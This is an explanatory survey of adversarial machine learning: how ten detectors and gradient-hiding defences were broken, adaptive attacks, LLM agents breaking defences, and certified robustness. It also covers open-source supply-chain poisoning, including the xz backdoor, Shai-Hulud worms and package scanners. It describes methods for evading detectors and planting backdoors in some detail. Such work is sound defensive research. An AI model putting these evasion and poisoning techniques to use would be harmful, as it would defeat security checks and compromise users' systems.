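Because classifying adversarial examples correctly was hard, several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten such detectors against three attackers. One did not know that the detector existed, one knew how it worked but not its trained parameters, and one knew both. All ten detectors failed against an attacker who targeted them.

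Two of the detectors used a neural network trained to recognise adversarial examples. They caught about 98% of altered digits when the attacker was unaware of them. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the classifier and the detector together and succeeded every time, with only about 10% more alteration to the digits than fooling the classifier alone had required. On CIFAR-10, even when the attacker was unaware of them, the detectors caught 70% of the altered photographs while also flagging 40% of the harmless ones.

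Another detector looked for unusual values in the statistical components that normally vary least between images. It worked on digits simply because the attacks had changed pixels at the border, which are almost always exactly zero in those images. An attacker who noticed this could probably avoid changing the border, and Carlini and Wagner found no such difference between normal and attacked photographs.

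The best of the ten ran the network many times, switching off a random selection of its units each time, and raised an alarm if the answers varied too much. It caught 95% of altered photographs from the attacker who was unaware of it. It still caught 60% of the examples from Carlini and Wagner's first attack designed for it, and the defence would have looked fairly sound if they had stopped there. They then rewrote the attack so that each example had to fool many of the randomly reduced networks at once, and 98% of the new examples succeeded. The new attack had to alter the photographs about five times as much, but a person still could not see the changes.

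### Defences that only hid the gradient

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from papers that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven made the gradient useless to an attacker but did not remove the adversarial examples.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before passing the image to the network. Pixels at 0.32 and 0.33 both become 0.3, so a tiny change has no effect and the gradient is zero, which gives the attack program no direction to follow. But moving the pixel from 0.32 to 0.36 raises the rounded value to 0.4, so harmful changes still exist.

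Athalye and colleagues got past steps like this by running the defence as usual but computing the gradient as if the step left the image unchanged. The rounded image is close to the original, so this gradient is roughly right, which is enough over many steps. Where a defence relied on randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Where a long chain of computation made the gradient vanish or explode, they rewrote the problem in variables that avoided the chain. They completely broke six of the seven defences that hid the gradient and partly broke the seventh. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not hide it, kept 47% accuracy under attack.

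They also listed warning signs that a defence is hiding its gradient:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than a multi-step one.
- An attack without access to the model's parameters does better than one with full access.
- Some inputs resist an attack that may change them without limit, even though such an attacker could replace the whole picture.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
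- Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate.

### Testing by people who know the defence

These results persuaded researchers to test new defences with adaptive attacks. Almost none did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then broke all thirteen of the recent defences they examined, almost all of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks.

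The original tests had often reused an attack that defeated some earlier defence, without redesigning it for the new one. The attacks that worked used only well-known tools and were simpler than the ones that had failed. Besides knowing how a defence works, a tester therefore has to find the part it depends on, build the attack around that part, and keep revising when an attempt fails. A defence's own developers have less reason than an outsider to continue after the first failed attack.

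*A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) documents an outsider's attack on a newly published detector. The attack took two and a half hours from the first look at the code, a time the paper describes as fairly typical.

Tramèr and colleagues thought that adaptive attacks could not be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking agents built on language models to break published defences. One agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of the real ones, and a stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. Models have improved greatly since those March 2025 results, so defenders should not assume that attackers need a human expert.

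### A common test and the best scores

Because every adaptive attack is different, scores from separate papers are hard to compare. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack as a standard test in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It combines two versions of projected gradient descent with an attack that looks for the smallest successful change and one that tries random changes without using gradients. A model gets credit for an image only if it classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Using several attacks helps because a defence can defeat one completely and still fail against another. Croce and Hein also fixed all the settings in advance, so nobody can make a defence look strong by tuning the attack badly.

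RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks, because a fixed test cannot target each defence's particular weakness. Salvatore and colleagues point out that the score is still an upper limit on a model's true robustness, because someone may find a stronger attack.

When Bunzel examined the leaderboard in July 2026, its newest model dated from 2024. The table shows the accuracy of the most robust model in each category and of the best ordinary model. CIFAR-100 has 100 kinds of object, compared with ten in CIFAR-10, and ImageNet has larger photographs.

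| Images and permitted change | Most robust model, under attack | The same model, unaltered images | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each colour value by up to 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, total change of up to 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, each colour value by up to 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, each colour value by up to 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

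The first row shows real progress since Mądry and colleagues' 45.8%, but the best model still gets about 6% of the CIFAR-10 photographs wrong without any attack, and attacks make it get another 18% wrong. The photographs are tiny, and there is a strict limit on how much the attacker may change them.

Larger models and more data will probably not close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how robustness on CIFAR-10 grows with computing power and predicted that it would level off near 90%. Matching human performance with existing methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. Part of the remaining error comes from the test. In a small study, people also scored only about 90% on the altered pictures, because some changes made the picture look like a different object.

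Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the difficulty. A CIFAR-10 photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers, but real photographs of cats vary along only about 20 independent dimensions. The images that an ordinary network confidently labels "cat" vary along about 3,060, and they fill so much of the space of possible images that almost any picture is close to one. Among 18 networks, the more robust ones had fewer of these dimensions, though even the best had far more than the real photographs. This correlation does not prove that reducing the number of dimensions would make a network robust.

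### A guarantee for small changes

A score from AutoAttack depends on the attacks in it. Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter presented in its standard form in 2019, instead gives a mathematical guarantee for each input. The system makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the network gives the top answer to a noisy copy with probability at least p, and p is above one half, then no change shorter than

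R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the system's answer. Length is again the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal distribution that has a share p of the distribution below it, and for p = 0.99 it is 2.326. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is therefore

R = 0.5 × 2.326 = 1.16.

This is because altering the input moves the cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case, the boundary of the top answer is at right angles to the cloud's path, 2.326 standard deviations from its centre. A change of length 1.0 moves the cloud two standard deviations towards the boundary, and the top answer still gets about 63% of the votes. A change of length 1.16 reduces its share to half, and another answer can win.

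That radius allows only small changes. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph, it lets each value change by about 0.021, or 5 steps out of 255, compared with the 8 allowed on RobustBench. Turning a single black pixel white changes three colour values from 0 to 1, a distance of √3, or about 1.73, which is outside the guarantee. Most stickers and rotations are also outside it, and the guarantee does not directly apply to words added to an email or bytes added to a program.

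The guarantee is also only that the answer will stay the same, so a wrong answer can have a certified radius too. The system has to estimate p by sampling, and to be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99, it needs 688 noisy copies if all get the same answer, and more if any differ. Less certain inputs get much less protection, with a radius of only 0.13 at p = 0.6. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that certified radii are typically smaller than changes people cannot see, and that no current defence combines provable guarantees, practical robustness and scalability.

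### When nobody can list the permitted changes

Adversarial training, AutoAttack and smoothing all need a definition of what the attacker may change. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models have made adversarial problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. With images, the attacker could change each pixel by at most, say, 8/255, success meant a wrong label, and attackers could use gradients to find strong attacks. With a language model, the attacker can send any text. "Harmful output" has no formal definition, so researchers often ask another language model to judge it, and that judge can be wrong or open to attack. Gradients also work poorly on text, and when the paper was written, people still found stronger attacks than programs did. Companies change their models without notice, which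 makes results hard to repeat.

Rando and colleagues consider the reply that researchers have simply moved from a toy problem to the real one. The reply has some merit, since the real attackers in earlier sections did not keep to a pixel limit. Rando and colleagues also grant that newer models are generally harder to attack, but they see little progress against worst-case attacks. They advise researchers to keep studying some narrow, precisely defined problems, because a field that cannot solve those is unlikely to solve broader ones.

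Malware detection falls between the two. Success is easy to define, because the harmful program either gets past the detector and runs or it does not. But the set S would have to contain every working program that does the same harm, and nobody can list those.

Researchers can test detectors on files that have evaded other products. *EMBER2024* (2025) is a public dataset of more than 3.2 million harmless and malicious files in six formats, with a separate "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files. Every antivirus product on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many products, initially missed the files in the challenge set. According to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), the detector released with the data catches 94.48% of malicious files in the ordinary test set at a false-positive rate of 1%, but does substantially worse on the challenge set. The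 drop shows that a good average score can hide poor performance on files that other defences have missed. It does not measure an adaptive attack, because the attackers had not designed those files to beat this detector.

### Signs of evasion

A successful evasion looks like a harmless item, so a security team has to look for traces of the attacker's preparation. None of the signs below is proof of an attack, and an attacker can avoid each of them.

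| Sign | How an attack produces it | Innocent explanation | How an attacker avoids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A run of nearly identical inputs | The attacker tries small changes and keeps the useful ones | A programmer submits successive versions of the same program | Working on a copy of the model, or spreading the inputs over many accounts |
| Scores just under the alarm threshold | The attacker stops as soon as an item gets through | Some harmless items are unusual | Continuing until the item looks clearly harmless |
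| Detectors that disagree | A change designed for one detector fails against another | One detector is out of date or raises more false alarms | Designing the change against both detectors |

Limiting the number of queries catches clumsy attackers more easily than skilled ones. The good-word attacks took thousands of test messages, but the winners of the phishing contest used only a few hundred queries. Monitoring for scores near the threshold would not have exposed Skylight Cyber's disguised password-stealing tool, because its score was almost the most harmless possible.

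Disagreement between detectors is most useful when they rely on different evidence, such as a file's contents and its behaviour when it runs. Comparing a model's answers before and after a small change to the input is a weaker version of the same idea. Carlini and Wagner found that blurring images corrected 80% of adversarial examples that barely fooled the classifier. The blur gave no protection once they included it in the attack.

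### Responding to a suspected evasion

The security team should isolate a suspicious item rather than delete it, and keep its score and the version of the model that scored it. Without these, nobody can reproduce the failure or check whether a fix works.

The next step is to examine the item by an independent method. An analyst can run a program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little harm, and watch what it does. A person can read an email and check its sender and links. A second classifier that uses the same features is a poor choice, because an adversarial example that evades one model often evades similar ones.

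If the item proves malicious, the team should search past traffic for similar items, since any that got through raised no alarm and some may have reached users months earlier. Attackers can easily vary each item, so a search for exact copies will miss most of them. It is better to search for the material that caused the wrong answer, such as a game's strings in a file unrelated to the game, and for things the attacker has to keep, such as a link or the program's harmful behaviour. The team can then isolate any matches too and check the machines and accounts they reached. A temporary rule can block the known trick while the developers work on the model.

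The search also supplies examples for retraining. The new training data should include harmless items that contain the same added material. Otherwise the model may learn to flag everything that contains it, which in the Cylance case could have included the game itself.

The retrained model then needs two tests. One uses ordinary traffic to check that the false-positive rate has not risen and that the model still catches other attacks. The other uses new attacks designed against the retrained model, because it may have learned to recognise only the old examples. If a slight variation of the trick still works, training on more examples may not help, and the developers may have to remove the feature that the attacker exploits.

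## How open-source packages are poisoned, 2016 to 2026

Code poisoning, unlike evasion, changes the software itself, and reading the source code may not reveal the change. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained why in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler turns source code into a program a machine can run, and Thompson described one with two hidden additions. When the compiler built the Unix login program, the first addition made that program accept a secret password. The second put both additions into every new copy of the compiler that it built. Thompson could then delete them from the compiler's source code, and later copies would still contain them. He concluded that people cannot fully trust code they did not write, however closely they inspect the source.

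### The routes into a package

Most attackers can use simpler methods than a doctored compiler. *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (Ladisa, Plate and colleagues, 2022) lists 107 ways to get harmful code into open-source software, at stages from the first code contribution to the final download. An attacker can promote a new package, give a package a name that people will confuse with a real one's, or subvert a real package.

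The first method was to give a package a name easily confused with another's. In 2016 Nikolai Tschacher, a student at the University of Hamburg, uploaded harmless packages with misspelt names to three registries for his thesis. Computers at about 17,000 internet addresses ran his code, and at least 43.6% of them gave it administrator rights. Criminals soon used the same method. In July and August 2017 someone published 36 related packages, including crossenv, which imitated the popular package cross-env. Twenty-five of the 36 appeared within half an hour.

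*Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) examined 174 malicious packages from 2015 to 2019 and found that 61% imitated the name of a real one, typically with a single character changed. That share partly reflects the habits of a few busy attackers, since 157 of the packages belonged to groups that shared code or depended on one another. Half the packages were available for more than 67 days before anyone publicly reported them.

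Attackers can also take over a real package, which lets them reach users who type its name correctly. In July 2018 someone got into the npm account of a maintainer of eslint-scope, part of a widely used tool for checking JavaScript code. The tool's developers later said the maintainer had reused a password from other sites and had not turned on two-factor authentication. The attacker published a version that stole npm tokens from the machines that installed it. A token lets a program publish packages without a password, so each theft could lead to another poisoned package.

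In the same year, another attacker got control of a package called event-stream by offering to take it over from its developer, who no longer wanted to maintain it. Event-stream had about 1.5 million downloads a week, and another 1,600 packages used it. The attacker added a dependency called flatmap-stream, and a later version of that dependency contained encrypted code. The decryption key was the package description of Copay, a bitcoin wallet, so the code could run only inside Copay, where it checked how much money a wallet held before stealing from it. The code did nothing on the machines of everyone else who installed event-stream, which helps explain why nobody noticed it until November.

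The next route exploited the way installers choose between sources. Many companies keep private packages on an internal server but also download public ones. If a company has a private package at version 1.4 and an outsider publishes one with the same name on npm as version 99.0, an installer that checks both sources and takes the higher version will install the outsider's. In 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan reported that he had used this method, now called dependency confusion, to run harmless code inside more than 35 organisations, including Apple and Microsoft. He had found many of the private names in files the companies had published by accident. In the December 2022 attack on PyTorch's nightly build, the attacker similarly published a package on PyPI under the name of a dependency that PyTorch kept on its own server, and the installer gave PyPI priority.

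Attackers can also leave the source code alone and compromise the build pipeline, the automated system that turns source code into a release. Many projects use GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs called workflows when code changes. In December 2024 an attacker proposed changes to Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition package, and hid commands in the branch names. A workflow ran the commands, which planted harmful files in a cache that the release job also used. The next two releases on PyPI contained a cryptocurrency miner, although the source code on GitHub was clean. Ohm and colleagues had warned four years earlier that builds sharing a cache could infect one another.

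### The xz backdoor, 2021 to 2024

The attack on xz Utils combined a gradual takeover of the project with a release that differed from its public source code. For years one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained xz Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. The programmer Russ Cox reconstructed the attack from public records in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

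In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, useful change, and many more followed. In the spring of 2022 other accounts complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to appoint another maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. He gave Tan more and more responsibility, and in March 2023 Tan produced a release for the first time. The complaining accounts had almost no other history online, so they were probably part of the plan. Nobody has publicly established who was behind them.

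In February 2024 Tan hid harmful code in two of the project's compressed test files. People have little reason to inspect such files, and some are deliberately corrupt to check that the program handles errors. The hidden code did nothing until a build script extracted it. Tan put that script in the release archive but not in the public repository.

The difference raised no suspicion because projects like xz normally add automatically generated files to their archives. Linux distributions, which assemble thousands of programs into a complete operating system, often built xz from the archive. Someone who reviewed only the repository would have missed the step that activated the backdoor. The altered script added the hidden code only when it was building a package for certain common Linux systems.

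The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH does not itself use xz, but some distributions had modified it to report its status to another part of the system, and that change caused it to load the xz library. The backdoor then replaced a function that OpenSSH uses to check keys, so anyone holding the attacker's secret key could run commands on the server without logging in.

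Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who also works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor by accident. He was measuring small changes in PostgreSQL's speed on a test version of Debian Linux and needed the machine to be otherwise idle, but failed login attempts were using a surprising amount of processor time. He timed one at about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. The login was slow because the backdoor was searching the program's memory for functions to replace. Freund also remembered some odd memory errors from a few weeks earlier, traced both problems to the xz library and published his findings on March 29, 2024.

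By then the two poisoned releases had reached the test editions of several distributions, but not the stable editions that most servers run. If the backdoor had run faster, it might well have gone unnoticed until it reached those too. Two weeks later the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, reported that strangers had made similar requests to become maintainers of one of its projects, but had not been given access.

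### Packages that spread themselves

The eslint-scope attacker stole tokens automatically but still needed to use them. In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud, after the sandworms in the novel *Dune*, automated that step too. The first report, according to JFrog's *Shai-Hulud npm supply chain attack*, concerned a package called @ctrl/tinycolor. The US cybersecurity agency CISA put the eventual number of compromised packages at more than 500. Such worms repeat a cycle:

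1. A programmer or build system installs an infected package, and its install script starts the malware.
2. The malware searches files, settings and sometimes memory for tokens, passwords and cloud keys.
3. It sends what it finds to the attacker, often by posting it in a new public repository under the victim's own account.
4. If it has found a token that can publish packages, it adds itself to the packages that the token controls and publishes new versions.
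5. Other machines install those versions, and the cycle starts again.

Trent (2026) points out in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* that the attacker needs to act only at the beginning. Build systems are especially valuable targets because they constantly install packages and often hold the credentials for publishing a project's releases.

The malware in a second wave that November was better disguised and harder to remove. Phoenix Security's *Shai-Hulud V2 Second Coming NPM's Latest Supply Chain Strikes Again* put the number of affected GitHub repositories at 26,000. Later worms started in other ways, including one in February 2026 that came from 19 packages with lookalike names. According to Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026), it waited 48 to 96 hours before the second stage of its attack, except on build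 systems, where it started that stage at once. Build systems often delete a machine as soon as the job ends, so a delayed second stage might never run.

In March a worm called CanisterWorm reached nearly 50 npm packages, as iTnews' *"CanisterWorm" supply chain malware attacks npm* reported. The security firm Aikido thought the attackers were probably TeamPCP, a group that had earlier stolen credentials from the build system of Trivy, a popular security scanner. Socket, another security firm, confirmed how the malware worked but did not name the attackers.

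The largest waves of the spring came from a variant called Mini Shai-Hulud. On May 11 and 12 it produced 403 malicious versions of 172 packages on npm and PyPI, according to Mend's *Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (2026). A week later an attacker took over an npm account that maintained 547 packages, many of them charting tools. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* (2026) counted 637 malicious versions of 317 packages published in 22 minutes. Socket's figures, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits Hundreds of npm Packages in AntV Ecosystem*, were 639 versions of 323 packages in about an hour.

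In nearly all of these versions, the malware could start through an ordinary install script or through an optional dependency that pointed to a second copy of the malware. That second copy appeared to be in the charting project's genuine GitHub repository. The attacker did not need access to that repository, because GitHub stores a project together with other people's copies of it, called forks, and a change made in a fork can be fetched through the original project's address. Someone who blocked the first install script could therefore still receive the second copy of the malware.

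On a build system, the malware could also use the system's identity to get permission to publish packages, and then sign them. A poisoned package would then carry a validly signed provenance attestation, which is a record of the source code and build process that produced it.

Microsoft (2026) found that the malware quit unless it was running in GitHub Actions on Linux. But SafeDep examined an identical file and described functions for programmers' own computers, including some that read password managers and others that restarted the malware later. Anyone who installed an affected version on a laptop therefore has reason to treat the laptop as infected. GitHub, which owns npm, removed 640 packages and cancelled 61,274 tokens that attackers could have used to publish more.

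That month TeamPCP also released the worm's source code, so people who could not have written it could now carry out such attacks. The Hacker News' *Four Malicious npm Packages Deliver Infostealers and Phantom Bot DDoS Malware* (2026) describes an almost unchanged copy in a package called chalk-tempalte. The package used the oldest method of attack, a misspelled name, to imitate chalk-template. It appeared about a week after the release and had 825 downloads.

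In August a new worm, ChainDrop, began in the release pipeline of keyv, a package for storing data. The attackers used keyv's own GitHub Actions workflow to publish a poisoned version, so they did not need a maintainer's npm password. *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026), a Russian summary of research by the security firm StepSecurity, reports 2,212 malicious releases of 444 packages. The worm received commands through the public Ethereum blockchain, which no registry or hosting company can take down. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) describes four npm releases in which Shai-Hulud returned in September, after 111 days.

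Some attackers now change repositories directly. In November, a campaign called wfx-loot used 4,837 stolen GitHub accounts to test for write access to 61,764 repositories. About one in six of its test proposals went to repositories that the stolen account did not own but could change. The malware ran in more than 1,800 repositories and stole their workflows' credentials, according to Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026). It usually reversed its change within a minute and deleted the logs, so the only trace was often a gap in the numbering of workflow runs. A few projects publish packages automatically whenever their code changes, and their pipelines passed the malware on to users. One of these packages, written in Go, was harmless to people who installed it because the malware was in a workflow file that Go never runs.

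### How many packages are malicious

Sonatype, which sells protection against such attacks, counted more than 450,000 new malicious open-source components in 2025. Ohm and colleagues, who relied on published reports, could identify only 469 malicious packages up to 2019. Attacks have clearly become more common, but the two numbers are not comparable because Sonatype scans registries itself.

Such totals also combine packages that do very different amounts of harm. In November 2025, Amazon's security researchers reported more than 150,000 npm packages published to collect cryptocurrency rewards. These packages clogged the registry but did not steal users' passwords. One such campaign can raise a total by a third, while a single poisoned release of a popular package barely changes it.

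Counts of the packages affected by a single attack also vary. StepSecurity counted 444 packages in ChainDrop, but Aikido counted more than 1,300, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. Firms stop counting at different times and may disagree on whether to include clean packages that depend on infected ones.

Download figures can exaggerate the harm even more. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports the combined installs of the infected packages. Three of them (keyv, flat-cache and file-entry-cache) together have about 450 million downloads a week, which accounts for nearly all of the two billion a month. But file-entry-cache depends on flat-cache, which depends on keyv, so installing file-entry-cache can count as three downloads. The figure also covers every version of the packages in an ordinary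 month, whereas only people who downloaded a poisoned version were at risk.

### When the harmful code runs

Of the packages that Ohm and colleagues studied, 56% started their attack during installation, 43% when a program used them, and 1% when someone ran their tests. But install scripts are an obvious place for defenders to look, and npm users can turn them off.

In November 2026 an attacker poisoned two releases of agent-framework, Microsoft's official Python toolkit for building AI agents, using another way to run code without waiting for anyone to use the package. Each time Python starts, it reads files with names ending in .pth from its packages folder and can run code they contain. The poisoned releases put such a file there, so any Python program on the machine could set off the malware, even one unrelated to agent-framework. The toolkit itself still worked normally.

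Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reported that the malware copied passwords and keys and also requested new ones from cloud services. Nobody has confirmed that the cloud services granted these requests. According to Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*, a project could have installed a poisoned release without specifying its exact version, because a requirement such as "version 1.26 or later" was enough.

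PyPI blocked the first release after 31 minutes. The attacker uploaded the second two minutes later, and it lasted about eight minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026). At the package's usual rate of about 287 downloads an hour, the two releases would have had fewer than 200 downloads in total. The second upload is more worrying than the download count because the attacker could still publish after PyPI blocked the first release. Two days later, none of the security firms had explained how the attacker had gained publishing access.

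Malware can also be written to act only on certain machines. In Ohm and colleagues' collection, 41% of packages checked a condition before acting, such as the operating system or the presence of another package. These checks help an attacker choose victims and hide the code from automated scanners that run a package in isolation to see what it does.

DevGating, a campaign that the security firm Island described in December 2026, uses both methods. It began in September and consists of eight small Python packages, published in pairs from separate accounts. In the latest pair, mailreader is a working mail tool that includes harmful data disguised as a settings file. The code that loads the data is in confext, so a scanner that checks either package alone examines only half of the attack.

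The harmful part is also encrypted. Its key is the name of a component that Python normally loads with requests, a very popular package for fetching web pages. If a scanner tests mailreader without first loading requests, the malware can't decrypt itself and does nothing. In a real project that already uses requests, it decrypts itself and plants a .pth file that remains after the programmer removes the package. The Hacker News' *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (2026) reported that Island had not seen anyone take a key from the victim's loaded packages before. The event-stream attack used a similar idea, but its key limited the malware to one bitcoin wallet, whereas this one works in a large share of Python projects.

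DevGating had probably done little damage by early December. Each package had at most a few hundred downloads by mid-November, and the final code it fetched was a harmless placeholder. However, the operator can replace the placeholder at any time, and an earlier wave installed a program for controlling the victim's computer remotely. Island reported the packages to PyPI on December 1, and they were still available the next day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *DevGating PyPI Malware Hides Until it Reaches Developers*.

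## Detecting and containing poisoned packages, 2018 to 2026

Poisoned versions of popular packages usually stay online for only a few hours. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed 12 attacks, from eslint-scope in 2018 to the March 2026 attack on axios, a widely used JavaScript package for making web requests. In each case the attacker used a maintainer's stolen account or token to publish malicious versions. The 41 versions were available for a median of 3.1 hours and, where the time is known, for at most 2.5 days. A project that doesn't install new versions right away therefore avoids most of them.

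### Fixing versions and waiting

A program's list of dependencies usually gives a range of acceptable versions, so an installer can pick up a new release without anyone deciding to use it. A lock file records the exact version of every package the program depends on, directly or indirectly, normally with a hash, a fingerprint computed from the package file's contents. If an attacker replaces the package file, the hash no longer matches and the installation stops. A lock file also keeps out new poisoned releases until the project updates its dependencies. It gives no protection during the update, when the tool records whatever version the registry offers. If that version is poisoned, later installations will accept it because its hash matches.

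If a project does not check hashes, an attacker with a stolen token could also add a harmful file to an old release that people already trusted. PyPI now prevents this by freezing older releases, according to Trent's *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026*. Stephane Robert's blog reports PyPI's estimate that the change would inconvenience 56 of its 15,000 most downloaded projects.

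A waiting period makes updates safer because the tool ignores any version younger than a set age, which gives scanners and other users time to find a poisoned one. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, trace the idea to Renovate, a tool that proposes dependency updates. Renovate introduced a wait in 2019 because npm publishers could withdraw a package within 72 hours of publishing it, which broke projects that had already adopted it. In July 2025, GitHub added a waiting period to its own update tool, Dependabot, to improve security. Several installers, including npm and its alternative pnpm, have since done the same.

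In Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction, a one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious versions, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. But all 41 were hijacks of established packages, which have many users who are likely to notice a problem. Malicious packages that are obscure often stay available for months, as they did in Ohm and colleagues' collection. An attacker can also keep the harmful code inactive until the wait is over. Waiting also delays security fixes, unless the project exempts them.

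By default, pnpm waits until a version is one day old, but it accepts a newer one if no older version fits the requested range. The wait is strict only if users set the period themselves. Tanaka and colleagues found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects using Dependabot had adopted its waiting period, and most chose seven days. They excluded another project that had misnamed the setting and so delayed nothing.

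Some companies also keep a software bill of materials, a list of the components in each of their products. The list lets a company find affected products quickly once someone identifies a poisoned package, but it doesn't block the package. It can also miss attacks on programmers' computers, the machines at greatest risk. Help Net Security's *Open-source malware zeroes in on developer environments* reports Sonatype's finding that malicious packages in 2025 commonly ran during installation, before anyone had finished building the product. A poisoned testing tool can steal a programmer's passwords even if it never becomes part of the product and so never appears on the list.

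### Blocking install scripts

Malicious npm packages use install scripts far more often than ordinary ones do. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,420 malicious package versions and found that 72% abused install scripts. Earlier research cited in the paper found install scripts in only 2.2% of npm packages.

According to Robert, pnpm stopped running dependencies' scripts by default in January 2025. Version 12 of npm did the same in July 2026, as GitHub announced in *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). A project can still approve the packages whose scripts it needs, and npm records its choices in a file the whole team shares. GitHub (2026) explained before the release that the block also covers packages that have no script of their own but contain a file that makes npm compile code during installation.

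The new version also refuses packages fetched directly from a Git repository or a web address, unless the project allows them. This closes a gap in script blocking. GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) warned that a package fetched from Git could include settings that replaced the Git program with another one, allowing it to run code even with scripts turned off. The change should also stop the second copy of Mini Shai-Hulud, which reached victims through an optional dependency on GitHub.

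Blocking scripts does not stop code that runs when someone uses the package. In September 2026 an attacker poisoned @dforge-core/dforge-mcp, a server that connects AI assistants to other software. The malware, called GHAPPIER, started when someone launched the server, so script blocking would not have stopped it. Other attackers can also switch to code that runs when the package is used, and the 72% figure comes from a period when npm ran scripts automatically, so it is a poor forecast of how much future malware the new default will stop. A programmer who approves every script just to get a build working also loses the protection.

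### What package scanners catch

Scanners look for harmful code in a package before anyone uses it. A static scanner reads the code, while a behavioural (or dynamic) scanner runs it in an isolated environment and records what it does. Guo and colleagues tested 11 tools, some in several versions, on their malicious packages and on 7,288 popular harmless ones. The table shows six of the results. The last column is each tool's number of false alarms divided by the number of harmless packages.

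| Scanner | How it decides | Malicious packages caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntelGuard | A language model compares the code with reports of known malware | 93.8% | 1.5% |
| GuardDog | Rules look for suspicious scripts and addresses, and for private data flowing to the network | 89.9% | 2.5% |
| SAP, decision-tree version | A model trained on statistics about the files | 65.6% | 0.1% |
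| GENIE | Strict rules require strong evidence of theft | 46.1% | 0.1% |
| Packj, static | Flags any use of a long list of sensitive functions | 98.7% | 85.5% |
| Packj, behavioural | Runs the package and records its actions | 95.5% | 63.9% |

The results differ so much because harmful and harmless packages use the same functions. A build tool starts other programs, and so does malware. Packj's static version catches nearly everything by flagging any package that could do harm, which includes most of the harmless ones. GENIE's theft rule requires at least three kinds of system data to flow to the same web destination, so it misses an attacker who sends only two. Evidence from outside the package helps. Another tool in the test, SocketAI, used the same language model as IntelGuard but without the reports of known malware, and it caught only 44.4%. (Guo and colleagues had to rebuild SocketAI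 from its published description, so the original may do better.)

In 21% of the malicious packages, the only harmful part was the install command in the package's settings file, which tools that analyse code files do not examine. Scanners trained on old malware also become less effective over time. The SAP decision tree caught 87% of malware from 2021 but only 39% from 2023, because attackers had begun to write shorter, simpler code that resembled ordinary packages.

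Even IntelGuard, the most accurate scanner in the test, had a false-positive rate of 1.5%, which would be hard for a registry to manage. According to GitHub, people publish more than 30,000 npm packages a day, so that rate would mean about 450 false alarms daily. The real number might be lower, since popular packages like those in the test cause more false alarms than most. But PyPI started a trial of malware scanning in 2020 and ended it two years later because of false alarms, according to *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025).

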